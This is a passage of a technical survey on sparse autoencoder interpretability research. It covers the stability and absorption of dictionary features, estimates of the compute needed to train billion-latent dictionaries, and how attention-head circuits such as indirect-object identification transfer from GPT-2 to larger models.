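Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise the earlier study as finding that about a third of the latents are new when the width doubles. If that fraction stayed at a third, coverage would grow in proportion to width. In a dictionary of width $W$, $W/3$ latents would be new at the last doubling, $W/6$ at the one before, and so on, for a total of $2W/3$ distinct items.

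The number of latents counted as new depends on the cut-off for cosine similarity. Leask and colleagues count a latent as new even if its cosine similarity to one in a smaller dictionary is 0.6, although the two directions have a lot in common. They used a lower cut-off of 0.4 for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B. Their widest dictionary had 98,304 latents, so the study can't show whether the share of new latents would hold up in dictionaries with millions of latents.

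### Latents made of other latents

Some of the refined latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once. Simple splitting doesn't explain this, since a latent produced by splitting should resemble only the one it split from. Leask and colleagues illustrate a possible explanation using a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have one latent for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two of the six. A larger dictionary could have one latent for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square would activate only one. The sparsity objective favours the larger dictionary, even though the network has only six features. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 features would become 100 latents.

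To look for such combinations, the team trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and represented each of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary with about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so the large dictionary seems to combine much of what a small one lists separately.

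This doesn't show that the Einstein latent consists only of these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, which the model needs to answer questions about him. Shared parts also don't show that the model combines them to represent Einstein when it processes text.

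Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of atomic units, which don't break down further. Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that many latents in large ones aren't atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical set, and advise researchers to try several widths and use whichever suits the task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist. A model could have a fixed list of features that SAEs fail to find.

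### The same data with a different random seed

Uniqueness is easier to test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For an MLP in Pythia 160M, two dictionaries with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it.

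Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. A single training run therefore misses patterns that people can describe.

Some latents recur across training runs much more reliably than others, so the overlap between two dictionaries gives a poor estimate of the total number of features. Ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Applied to a 42% overlap between two dictionaries of 33,000 latents, the same method would give about 78,000 features, but it assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. If that were true, each feature would have a 42% chance of turning up in any run, and only 1.3% of one dictionary's latents would be missing from all of eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained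 nine dictionaries and found that about 35% were missing. The latents that don't recur could come from an enormous list of rare features, or they could be arbitrary choices.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked into this with 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on the training rule:

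| Training rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The older penalty method produces almost no unstable latents but reconstructs less accurately. Training the TopK dictionaries on ten times as much text lowered the unstable share only from 10% to about 8%, where it levelled off. These dictionaries agree with each other much more than Paulo and Belrose's do, perhaps partly because these are narrower.

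The unstable latents fire less often and mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable latents did, even when the team removed four times as many to offset their lower frequency.

Individual unstable latents rarely recur, but those from different runs occupy the same region of activation space. The main directions of that region in one run describe the unstable latents of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions describe the same plane, and each run learns one of them.

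If real unstable latents arise this way, adding up the new ones from every seed would inflate the count without revealing any new features. The comparison is loose, though, because the unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. The team also doesn't claim that all of them arise this way.

### A control with random weights

Researchers cannot count the real features by collecting interpretable latents from many runs, because interpretability is not enough to identify a real feature. The latents from the randomized Pythia models described earlier often scored as interpretable too.

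Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control on GPT-2 with random weights. The latents could still score high for interpretability, but most no longer recurred across seeds. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than a high interpretability score that a latent reflects something the model learned. It isn't proof, because some errors come from the training objective, which all the runs share.

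### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found one such error by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word. In one of the model's dictionaries, which has about 16,000 latents, one latent appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for "short" fires instead.

The "short" latent now carries the "starts with S" information in place of the main latent. Its direction has a small component along "starts with S", about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly and so contributes a similar amount. When the researchers switched it off, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

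"A is for Absorption" reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features. An SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the latent for the specific feature fired.

The sparsity objective causes this. Under the penalty described in the first section, two perpendicular latents of length 1, both firing at strength 1, incur a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along their sum, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, reproduces the activation just as well with a penalty of about 1.41. With TopK, merging the two frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

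Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption is harder to deal with than splitting. One of the dictionaries has separate latents for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a small l, and anyone who wants both can easily combine them. Absorption leaves gaps in what a latent detects, and these gaps can't be seen from its label. A latent for deception could fail to activate on one particular kind of deception because that kind has its own latent.

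It also makes counting harder, because parts of one feature sit inside latents for particular words, which a count would treat as separate features.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to repair absorption with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. They chose a series of sizes $\mathcal{M}$ and trained one SAE to give a good reconstruction at every size:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

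Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. (The full loss adds a term to prevent dead latents.) Suppose the sizes are 1,000 and 16,000, "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 latents, and "short" comes later. The first 1,000 have to reconstruct the word "short" without the later latent, so training encourages "starts with S" to fire on it. The later latent then only has to add what the first 1,000 leave out.

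In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had a separate latent. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. Their results on practical tasks, such as detecting or erasing a concept, mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse.

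This suggests that some of the damage from widening a dictionary is avoidable. It doesn't establish how many features there are, because the researchers choose the nested sizes and therefore the number of levels of detail. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that different training runs will produce the same useful latents.

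### When an SAE could recover a fixed list

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui and colleagues assume that a fixed list of features exists and work out when an SAE can recover it. In their model, each feature is on or off independently of the others, and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by strength. The SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions to encode and decode.

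They prove that if the overlapping features are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions give the lowest possible reconstruction loss for such an SAE. Even with those directions, the SAE can compute the wrong strengths. For example, if the features along the first section's three arrows, which are 120 degrees apart, have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, measuring along the first arrow gives 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3. The other two arrows give 0 and −0.3, and the cut-off turns the −0.3 into zero. The SAE therefore gives the first feature less than half its true strength and the other two none, although its dictionary has the correct direction for all three.

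The problem disappears in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active at once. The true directions are then optimal, and if the dictionary's width equals the number of features, they are the only optimum apart from their order.

These conditions are far from those in a frontier model. Published dictionaries have tens or hundreds of latents active on each token, and nobody knows how many features there are, so the width can't be set to match. Independence excludes hierarchies such as "short" and "starts with S", which are where absorption occurs. The proof for the sparse limit also requires that no two feature directions have a positive cosine. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions, so a layer 8,192 wide could have at most 16,384 features, far fewer than the billions that OpenAI suggested.

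The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a wide enough SAE will find the true features. But it also weakens the case against a fixed list of features, since SAEs could describe the features inaccurately even if such a list existed.

### What there is to count

People who think there is a fixed list of features can attribute most of the disagreement between dictionaries to SAE training. Anthropic conjectured in an earlier study of a one-layer model that a large enough dictionary might find the true features. The new latents found by stitching fit that idea, as do the latents that recur in nearly every GPT-2 run. Matryoshka SAEs show that a different training objective can remove some of the distortion that training introduces. If this view is right, the number of features is definite but current tools can't measure it.

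Paulo and Belrose see features as categories that can be divided into smaller ones. Both one latent and eleven latents for San Francisco would then be correct, at different levels of detail, just as the number of places on a map depends on its scale. The Einstein example complicates this view because he belongs under both "scientist" and "German", so the categories overlap and don't form a tree.

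More radically, single directions may often be the wrong unit to count. Feature manifolds have no obvious number of parts, and the shared region of unstable latents in GPT-2 also suggests this. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that a concept spread over several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of latents, so we should expect different seeds to find different sets. Counting subspaces and their dimensions would then make more sense. But this can't be the full explanation either, because about half of the latents in the main GPT-2 experiment recur individually in almost every run.

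The evidence best fits a mixture in which some latents behave like entries on a fixed list and others look like the result of one of many possible ways to divide a region. The proportions in a frontier model are unknown, and the low overlap for Llama 3 8B is a reason not to assume they match GPT-2's.

### Too few and too many in the same dictionary

An undercount can be well defined relative to a specific list of concepts, even without a true total. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary has 11 latents for San Francisco but none for about 13 of the 32 London boroughs. It therefore heavily overcounts San Francisco relative to a list of cities and undercounts London relative to a list of boroughs.

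Training can easily produce both errors, for the same reason that an SAE may tile a common manifold before it covers a rare feature. Suppose one concept appears once in 10,000 tokens, and splitting its latent reduces the error on those tokens by 2%. Another appears once in a million tokens, and giving it a latent would remove all of its error. If both start with the same error per occurrence, the split reduces average error twice as much, so the common concept gets a second latent before the rare one gets its first.

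Subtracting a dictionary's width from an estimate of the total number of features therefore doesn't give the number missing. Some latents are refinements or duplicates, and some concepts that seem missing may already be present as combinations of latents. The same is true of larger dictionaries. One with a billion live latents should cover much rarer boroughs, but it would also have about 900 latents for San Francisco if the city kept its present share.

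## What a billion-latent dictionary would cost to train

Nobody has published a dictionary with the billion live latents that the frequency rule requires for once-in-a-billion concepts, in large part because training one would take so much compute.

### Why cost rises faster than width

The encoder computes a number for every latent on every token, so doubling the dictionary's width doubles the compute per token. The extra latents are meant to capture rarer features, so the SAE must train on more text to get enough examples of them. If the rarest feature becomes half as common each time the width doubles, the amount of text must also double, and the total compute rises fourfold.

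Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet with many combinations of width and training steps, and found the combination with the lowest loss for each compute budget. As the budget grew, the best width and the best number of steps both rose as power laws, and width rose somewhat faster. If both had risen equally fast, training compute would grow with the square of the width, so the measured trend implies slightly slower growth. They warn that the trend may change at larger budgets.

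This analysis finds the dictionary with the lowest loss, and rare features hardly affect the loss. Gao and colleagues call the approach arguably unprincipled because SAEs are trained for their latents, not their reconstructions. They also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so total compute grew roughly as $n^{1.65}$. Going from 16 million latents to a billion would then take 14 times as many tokens and about 860 times as much compute.

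"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" points out that the amount of training text cannot keep growing more slowly than the dictionary's width, because the text each latent learns from would shrink towards zero. If text grew in proportion to width, training the billion-latent dictionary would take about 3,600 times as much compute as training the one with 16 million.

### An estimate for one layer

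A rough estimate of the absolute cost needs four assumptions:

- The dictionary describes one layer with a residual stream 8,192 wide, as in the earlier capacity calculations.
- It has one billion latents, all of them live. Each has an encoder direction and a decoder direction of 8,192 numbers, which makes $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ parameters.
- Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token. This is a standard approximation for neural networks, and Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, apply it to SAEs.
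- The SAE must see a feature 1,000 times to learn it. For a feature that appears once in a billion tokens, that takes $10^{12}$ tokens.

Multiplying these together gives

$$6 \times (1.6 \times 10^{13}) \times 10^{12} \approx 10^{26} \text{ operations}$$

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. Training the dictionary would therefore take about five times as much compute as GPT-4 and a fifth as much as Grok 4. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take about a month to train it.

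Training the dictionary for a single layer would take more compute than training the model it describes. An open model of this width has about 70 billion parameters, and training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The dictionary has over 200 times as many parameters and is trained on a tenth as many tokens, so on these assumptions it takes over 20 times as much compute to train. Such a model has about 80 layers, and training a dictionary of this size for every layer would take about 1,900 times as much compute as training the model. Templeton and colleagues expected full coverage of Claude 3 Sonnet to take much more compute than training the model, and said that this would not be tenable.

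The number of sightings is the weakest of the four assumptions. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens, so a feature that appears once in 16 million tokens came up about 2,500 times. Even so, they lacked the compute to train the dictionary to convergence. By that standard, 1,000 sightings is modest. If 100 were enough, the compute required would fall to 10²⁵ operations. Text chosen for its rare features, as in the specialist dictionaries, would also provide more sightings per token, but only for subjects chosen in advance.

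Existing suites are feasible to train because their dictionaries are narrow. Producing all of *Gemma Scope* (Google DeepMind, 2024) took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. For its successor, Google DeepMind (2025) trained over 1 trillion parameters in total, about a sixteenth of the number a single billion-latent dictionary would have. Smaller teams struggle to train even narrow suites. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training full suites as still highly resource-intensive. The team used 14 GPUs and released dictionaries for only the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

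### Sparse kernels and dead latents

An SAE training step has six main computations, and five of them can skip almost all the latents. Once TopK has chosen, say, the 100 strongest latents for a token, the decoder only adds up 100 directions, and the gradients only involve those 100 latents. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called sparse kernels, that skip the rest. The encoder's first pass can't skip any latents, because the SAE has to compute all billion values before it can tell which are largest.

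Only one of the six computations remains at full size, so the theoretical saving is up to sixfold. A sixfold saving would lower the estimate to 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than training GPT-4 took. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes. That tenfold difference also includes the benefit of splitting the dictionary well across GPUs. They split their dictionary of 16 million latents 512 ways. Because they trained that dictionary on GPT-4, these savings are the best supported at large scale.

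Dead latents increase the compute needed per live latent, because the encoder computes their values too. A billion live latents would take nearly three times the estimated compute per token at the dead rate of Anthropic's largest dictionary, but only about 8% more than the estimate at OpenAI's rate. To revive dead latents, OpenAI used an extra loss term that trains them to help predict the remaining reconstruction error, which adds only about 10% to the compute. If OpenAI's fixes had worked equally well on Anthropic's SAEs, Anthropic could have got more than twice as many live latents for the same compute.

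### Mixture-of-experts dictionaries

The encoder's first pass takes less compute if it compares each token with only part of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues suggested doing this with a mixture of experts, a design already common in language models. Mudide and colleagues built such an SAE, the Switch SAE, which divides the latents among many small SAEs, or experts. A router, a small network trained along with the experts, sends each activation to one of them. An extra loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts.

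With $M$ latents, $N$ experts and a residual stream $d$ wide, the cost per token becomes

$$6 \times \frac{2Md}{N}$$

plus a small amount for the router. If a billion latents were divided among 1,000 experts, each token would cost about as much as in a dictionary with a million latents. The design also saves memory, because the encoder no longer has to store a billion values for every token in a batch.

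The drawback is that different experts can learn the same feature. A feature such as "London" can occur in texts about football, finance or the weather, and if the router sends these to different experts, each expert needs its own London latent. In Mudide and colleagues' Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of the latents had a near-duplicate, compared with none in ordinary TopK SAEs. Because of this duplication, the Switch SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs of the same width.

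Switch SAEs often needed about a tenth of the compute to reach the same error as TopK SAEs, which is a fairer measure of the reduction in compute than the number of experts. This test used the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which is 768 wide. Switch SAEs were less accurate than TopK SAEs of equal width, but the gap narrowed as the SAEs grew, and Mudide and colleagues suggest that it might become imperceptible at large scale. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model they tried, a Switch SAE with 65,536 latents explained 95.5% of the variance in the residual stream, compared with 96.1% for TopK. The design did worse on the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks.

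Rare features are a harder case than average error. If the router spread a feature's 1,000 occurrences evenly over ten experts, each expert would train on only 100 of them. The SAE might then need more text, which would reduce the saving.

In a later study, *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that the original Switch SAE design with 24,576 latents failed to beat a TopK SAE with 768 latents that used the same compute per token. They attribute this to duplicate latents. Their experts may also have been too small, with 768 latents each, compared with 24,576 each in Mudide and colleagues' equal-compute test.

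Xu and colleagues' own design sends each token to several experts and keeps the strongest latents across all of them. It also amplifies differences between the encoder directions within each expert, which discourages duplicates. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing mixture-of-experts SAEs. This design should be better suited to features that span several subjects, but the experiments covered only one layer of GPT-2.

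*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reduces the encoder's work in another way, by building latents from shared parts. Four parts of one kind and four of another form 16 latents, one for each pair, so the encoder computes eight values instead of 16. A latent can fire only if both of its parts do. On models with up to about 2 billion parameters and dictionaries of up to about 65,000 latents, this approach cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% and lowered the explained variance by less than one percentage point.

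Larger groups would save much more. A thousand parts of each kind would yield a million latents from 2,000 values. But every latent would share its parts with many others, and it is unclear whether a model's features have that structure. In the main experiments, the smaller set of parts had at most eight.

### Replaying stored activations

SAE training also needs activations, which come from running the language model on text. Researchers can save them to disk and train on them more than once. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested how much activations can be reused by training SAEs with about 16,000 to 128,000 latents on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For each width, they fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how many were unique.

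Explained variance rose quickly with the number of unique activations and then levelled off. For the smallest dictionary, 20 million activations replayed 64 times worked almost as well as 1.28 billion fresh ones, and reduced storage from 9.5 tebibytes to about 150 gibibytes. Across all combinations of width and training length, the recommended amounts reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64. Under a stricter standard for "almost as well", the reduction was only fourfold in one case. Each setting had a single training run, so how much the results vary between runs is unknown.

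Wider dictionaries needed more unique data. In the longest runs, the requirement doubled each time the width doubled, rising from 20 million activations to 160 million, or about 1,200 per latent. At that rate, a billion latents would need 1.2 trillion unique activations. This is slightly more than the trillion tokens assumed in the estimate above, so replay would save nothing there. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on extending the trend to a dictionary more than 7,000 times as wide as any in the study.

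Replay also can't supply a feature that is absent from the stored text. If a feature occurs independently with probability $p$ on each token, the chance that $U$ stored tokens don't contain it is

$$(1-p)^U$$

A feature that appears once in a billion tokens has an 85% chance of being absent from 160 million stored tokens and a 37% chance of being absent from a billion. Koriagin and colleagues chose their buffer sizes by explained variance, which rare features barely change. The plateau in explained variance therefore shows that the SAE has seen enough text to learn the features that matter for average error, but rare features may need much more.

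Even where replay works, it mainly saves disk space and the compute used to run the language model, because the SAE still has to process every replayed activation. For a dictionary with 16,000 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, running the model to the middle layer takes roughly ten times as many operations per token as training the SAE, so replay could greatly reduce the total compute. For a billion latents on a 70-billion-parameter model, running the whole model accounts for only about 0.1% of the compute, or just under 1% with ideal sparse kernels. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

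### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

Collecting activations can still be a serious practical obstacle, because ordinary research code runs large models very slowly. Goodfire solved this problem for Kimi K2 Thinking, from which it needed activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example of naive throughput, collecting them would take nearly a year.

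Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models to many users, to save the model's activations. Such programs are fast partly because they merge unrelated texts into one batch and split long texts into pieces, which makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. So Goodfire attached a record of the source text to each batch of activations. The GPU copies the activations into a spare area of its memory and continues with the next batch. Meanwhile, one process moves them to ordinary memory, and another sorts them back into their original texts and writes them to disk.

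The team also fed the model existing texts instead of having it generate new ones, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. The system handled 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could collect all 3 billion activations in about six hours, while a more naive approach would take close to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

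At the same speed, the ten machines would need 83 days to collect a trillion activations, which would fill about 11 petabytes. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes for the second *Gemma Scope*, so a large laboratory could manage both the time and the storage. The 3 billion tokens that Goodfire collected would support a much smaller dictionary. A feature must appear at least once every 3 million tokens to occur 1,000 times in that data, and the frequency rule associates that rate with about 3 million live latents.

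### What the savings add up to

The table combines the sixfold saving from sparse kernels with the tenfold saving from experts, on the assumption that the savings multiply and that both hold at these sizes.

| Dictionary | Savings applied | Operations, 1,000 sightings | Operations, 100 sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion latents, one layer | None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 billion latents, one layer | Sparse kernels | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
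| 1 billion latents, one layer | Sparse kernels and experts | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 1 billion latents at each of 80 layers | Sparse kernels | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 billion latents at each of 80 layers | Sparse kernels and experts | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 trillion latents, one layer | Sparse kernels and experts | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |

Only the sparse kernels have been used in a published run on a frontier model, and that dictionary was a sixtieth as wide. The tenfold saving from experts was measured on GPT-2 small. With the kernels alone, a laboratory that can afford to train a model like Grok 4 could probably afford a billion-latent dictionary for one layer. It might not want to, because OpenAI's scaling law predicts that the extra width would lower the reconstruction error only a little.

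A dictionary with a trillion latents, the top of OpenAI's range, would cost thousands of times as much to train as Grok 4, even with both savings. There would also be too little text, because collecting 1,000 examples of a feature that occurs once in a trillion tokens would take 100 times the 10 trillion tokens assumed for training the model.

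## Whether circuits found in small models reappear in larger ones

If training a billion-latent dictionary for every layer of a large model takes too much compute, researchers could study small models and hope that the results carry over. Most of the circuits researchers have worked out in detail come from models about the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. These circuits consist mostly of attention heads, so researchers can find them without a dictionary.

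A circuit could carry over to a larger model in four senses:

- The same algorithm: the larger model solves the task through the same steps.
- The same kinds of component: the larger model has heads that behave in the same way, though perhaps in a different role.
- A similar size: the larger model needs about as many components for the task.
- An equally complete explanation: the account of the circuit covers as much of the larger model's behaviour.

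A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a larger model could follow the same steps with ten times as many heads, or have familiar heads whose behaviour researchers can only partly explain.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a reader expects "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences, a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token. On the example sentence, the circuit works in three steps:

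1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads produce a similar signal by a longer route. They rely on previous token heads, which have already copied information about "John" to the next token, "went".
2. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal to the end of the sentence.
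3. Also at "to", name mover heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to into the output. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

Negative name mover heads lower the scores of the names they attend to, perhaps to hedge the model's predictions. Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying if the regular ones stop working.

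Wang and colleagues found the steps by working backwards from the output with a form of activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method as three runs of the model. The first run uses the normal prompt, and the second uses an altered prompt that lacks the information needed for the task. The third repeats one of these runs with a single component's activation replaced by its activation from the other. If the swap changes the answer a lot, the component matters for the task.

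For IOI, the team replaced Mary, John and John with three unrelated names in the altered prompt. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. They also used a refinement called path patching, which changes only the direct path from one head to the output or to a chosen group of later heads. This separates a head's own effect from effects that pass through other heads.

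Path patching to the output identified three heads near the end of the model as the name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team passed name tokens through their weights. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Path patching to the name movers then revealed four S-inhibition heads, and repeating the process led back to the duplicate token heads. Further tests showed that the first step mainly passes on where "John" appeared. Changing that position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

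To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages over the altered prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But they left the MLPs alone, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit's 26 heads replace the full set of heads when the rest of the model is intact.

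"Interpretability in the Wild" tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their logit differences. These stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference. GPT-2 small evidently has other ways of doing the task. Removing all three name movers reduced its logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

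A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. Judging circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore favour an explanation that omits heads the model is known to use.

In 2023, Hanna and colleagues identified a second circuit in GPT-2 small, which handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. This greater-than circuit relies on MLPs as well as attention heads, and shares almost none of its heads or their behaviour with the IOI circuit. The two circuits are therefore fairly independent test cases for larger models, which Wang and colleagues named as a challenge for future work.

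### GPT-2 medium and a second task

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. A small set of heads again drove the output, but some of them didn't attend to the two names as expected. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, analysed the model more fully and found every group of heads from the original circuit. One difference was that the negative head attended only to the second "John" and lowered that name's score, which helped the model instead of hindering it. This head was also the most important one for the result.

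They then tested whether the same circuit serves a different task, Colored Objects. The prompt gives one worked example, then describes a table with a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on it, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it is right only 49.6% of the time.

The first and last steps of the colour task resemble those of indirect object identification (IOI). Some attention heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. Between these steps, "content gatherer" heads collect information about the question, which directs the mover heads to the right answer. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Among the top 2% of heads for each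 task, 25 of 32, or 78%, were the same. That percentage depends on the cut-off, and the team acknowledges having no exact way to measure overlap.

The inhibition heads were also active in the Colored Objects task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one, whereas in IOI they suppress the wrong answer. Merullo and colleagues therefore adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the Colored Objects circuit work more like the IOI circuit. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

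This is stronger evidence than a list of similar heads, because the team used the explanation of one task to predict how to fix another. It supports the claim that the algorithm and the kinds of component transfer, though only from one GPT-2 model to the next size up.

### The Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints, so they could follow the circuits over 300 billion tokens of training. Besides IOI and greater-than, they tested whether models match pronouns to a name's gender and verbs to their subjects.

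Patching every connection in every checkpoint would have taken too long, so the study used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. The study then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

They checked each of the three steps of the IOI algorithm separately, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At the S-inhibition step, for example, they compared the effect of disabling the S-inhibition heads with that of disabling all the heads that feed into the name movers. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% at the final step. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed stable through the rest of training.

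The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped suddenly at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. Another head lost its role as a successor head just as a different head took on that role. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11. A list of head numbers can therefore go out of date as a single model trains, even when the description of the steps stays correct.

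The circuits also varied with model size. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its IOI circuit, while larger ones did. Negative heads helped in Pythia, as in GPT-2 medium, by lowering the score of the repeated name. So the same kind of component can play opposite roles in different models.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of circuit components was 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. Each figure comes from only a handful of model sizes, so together they suggest that circuits grow with model size but don't show how fast. That growth would still make circuits in larger models harder to inspect by hand.

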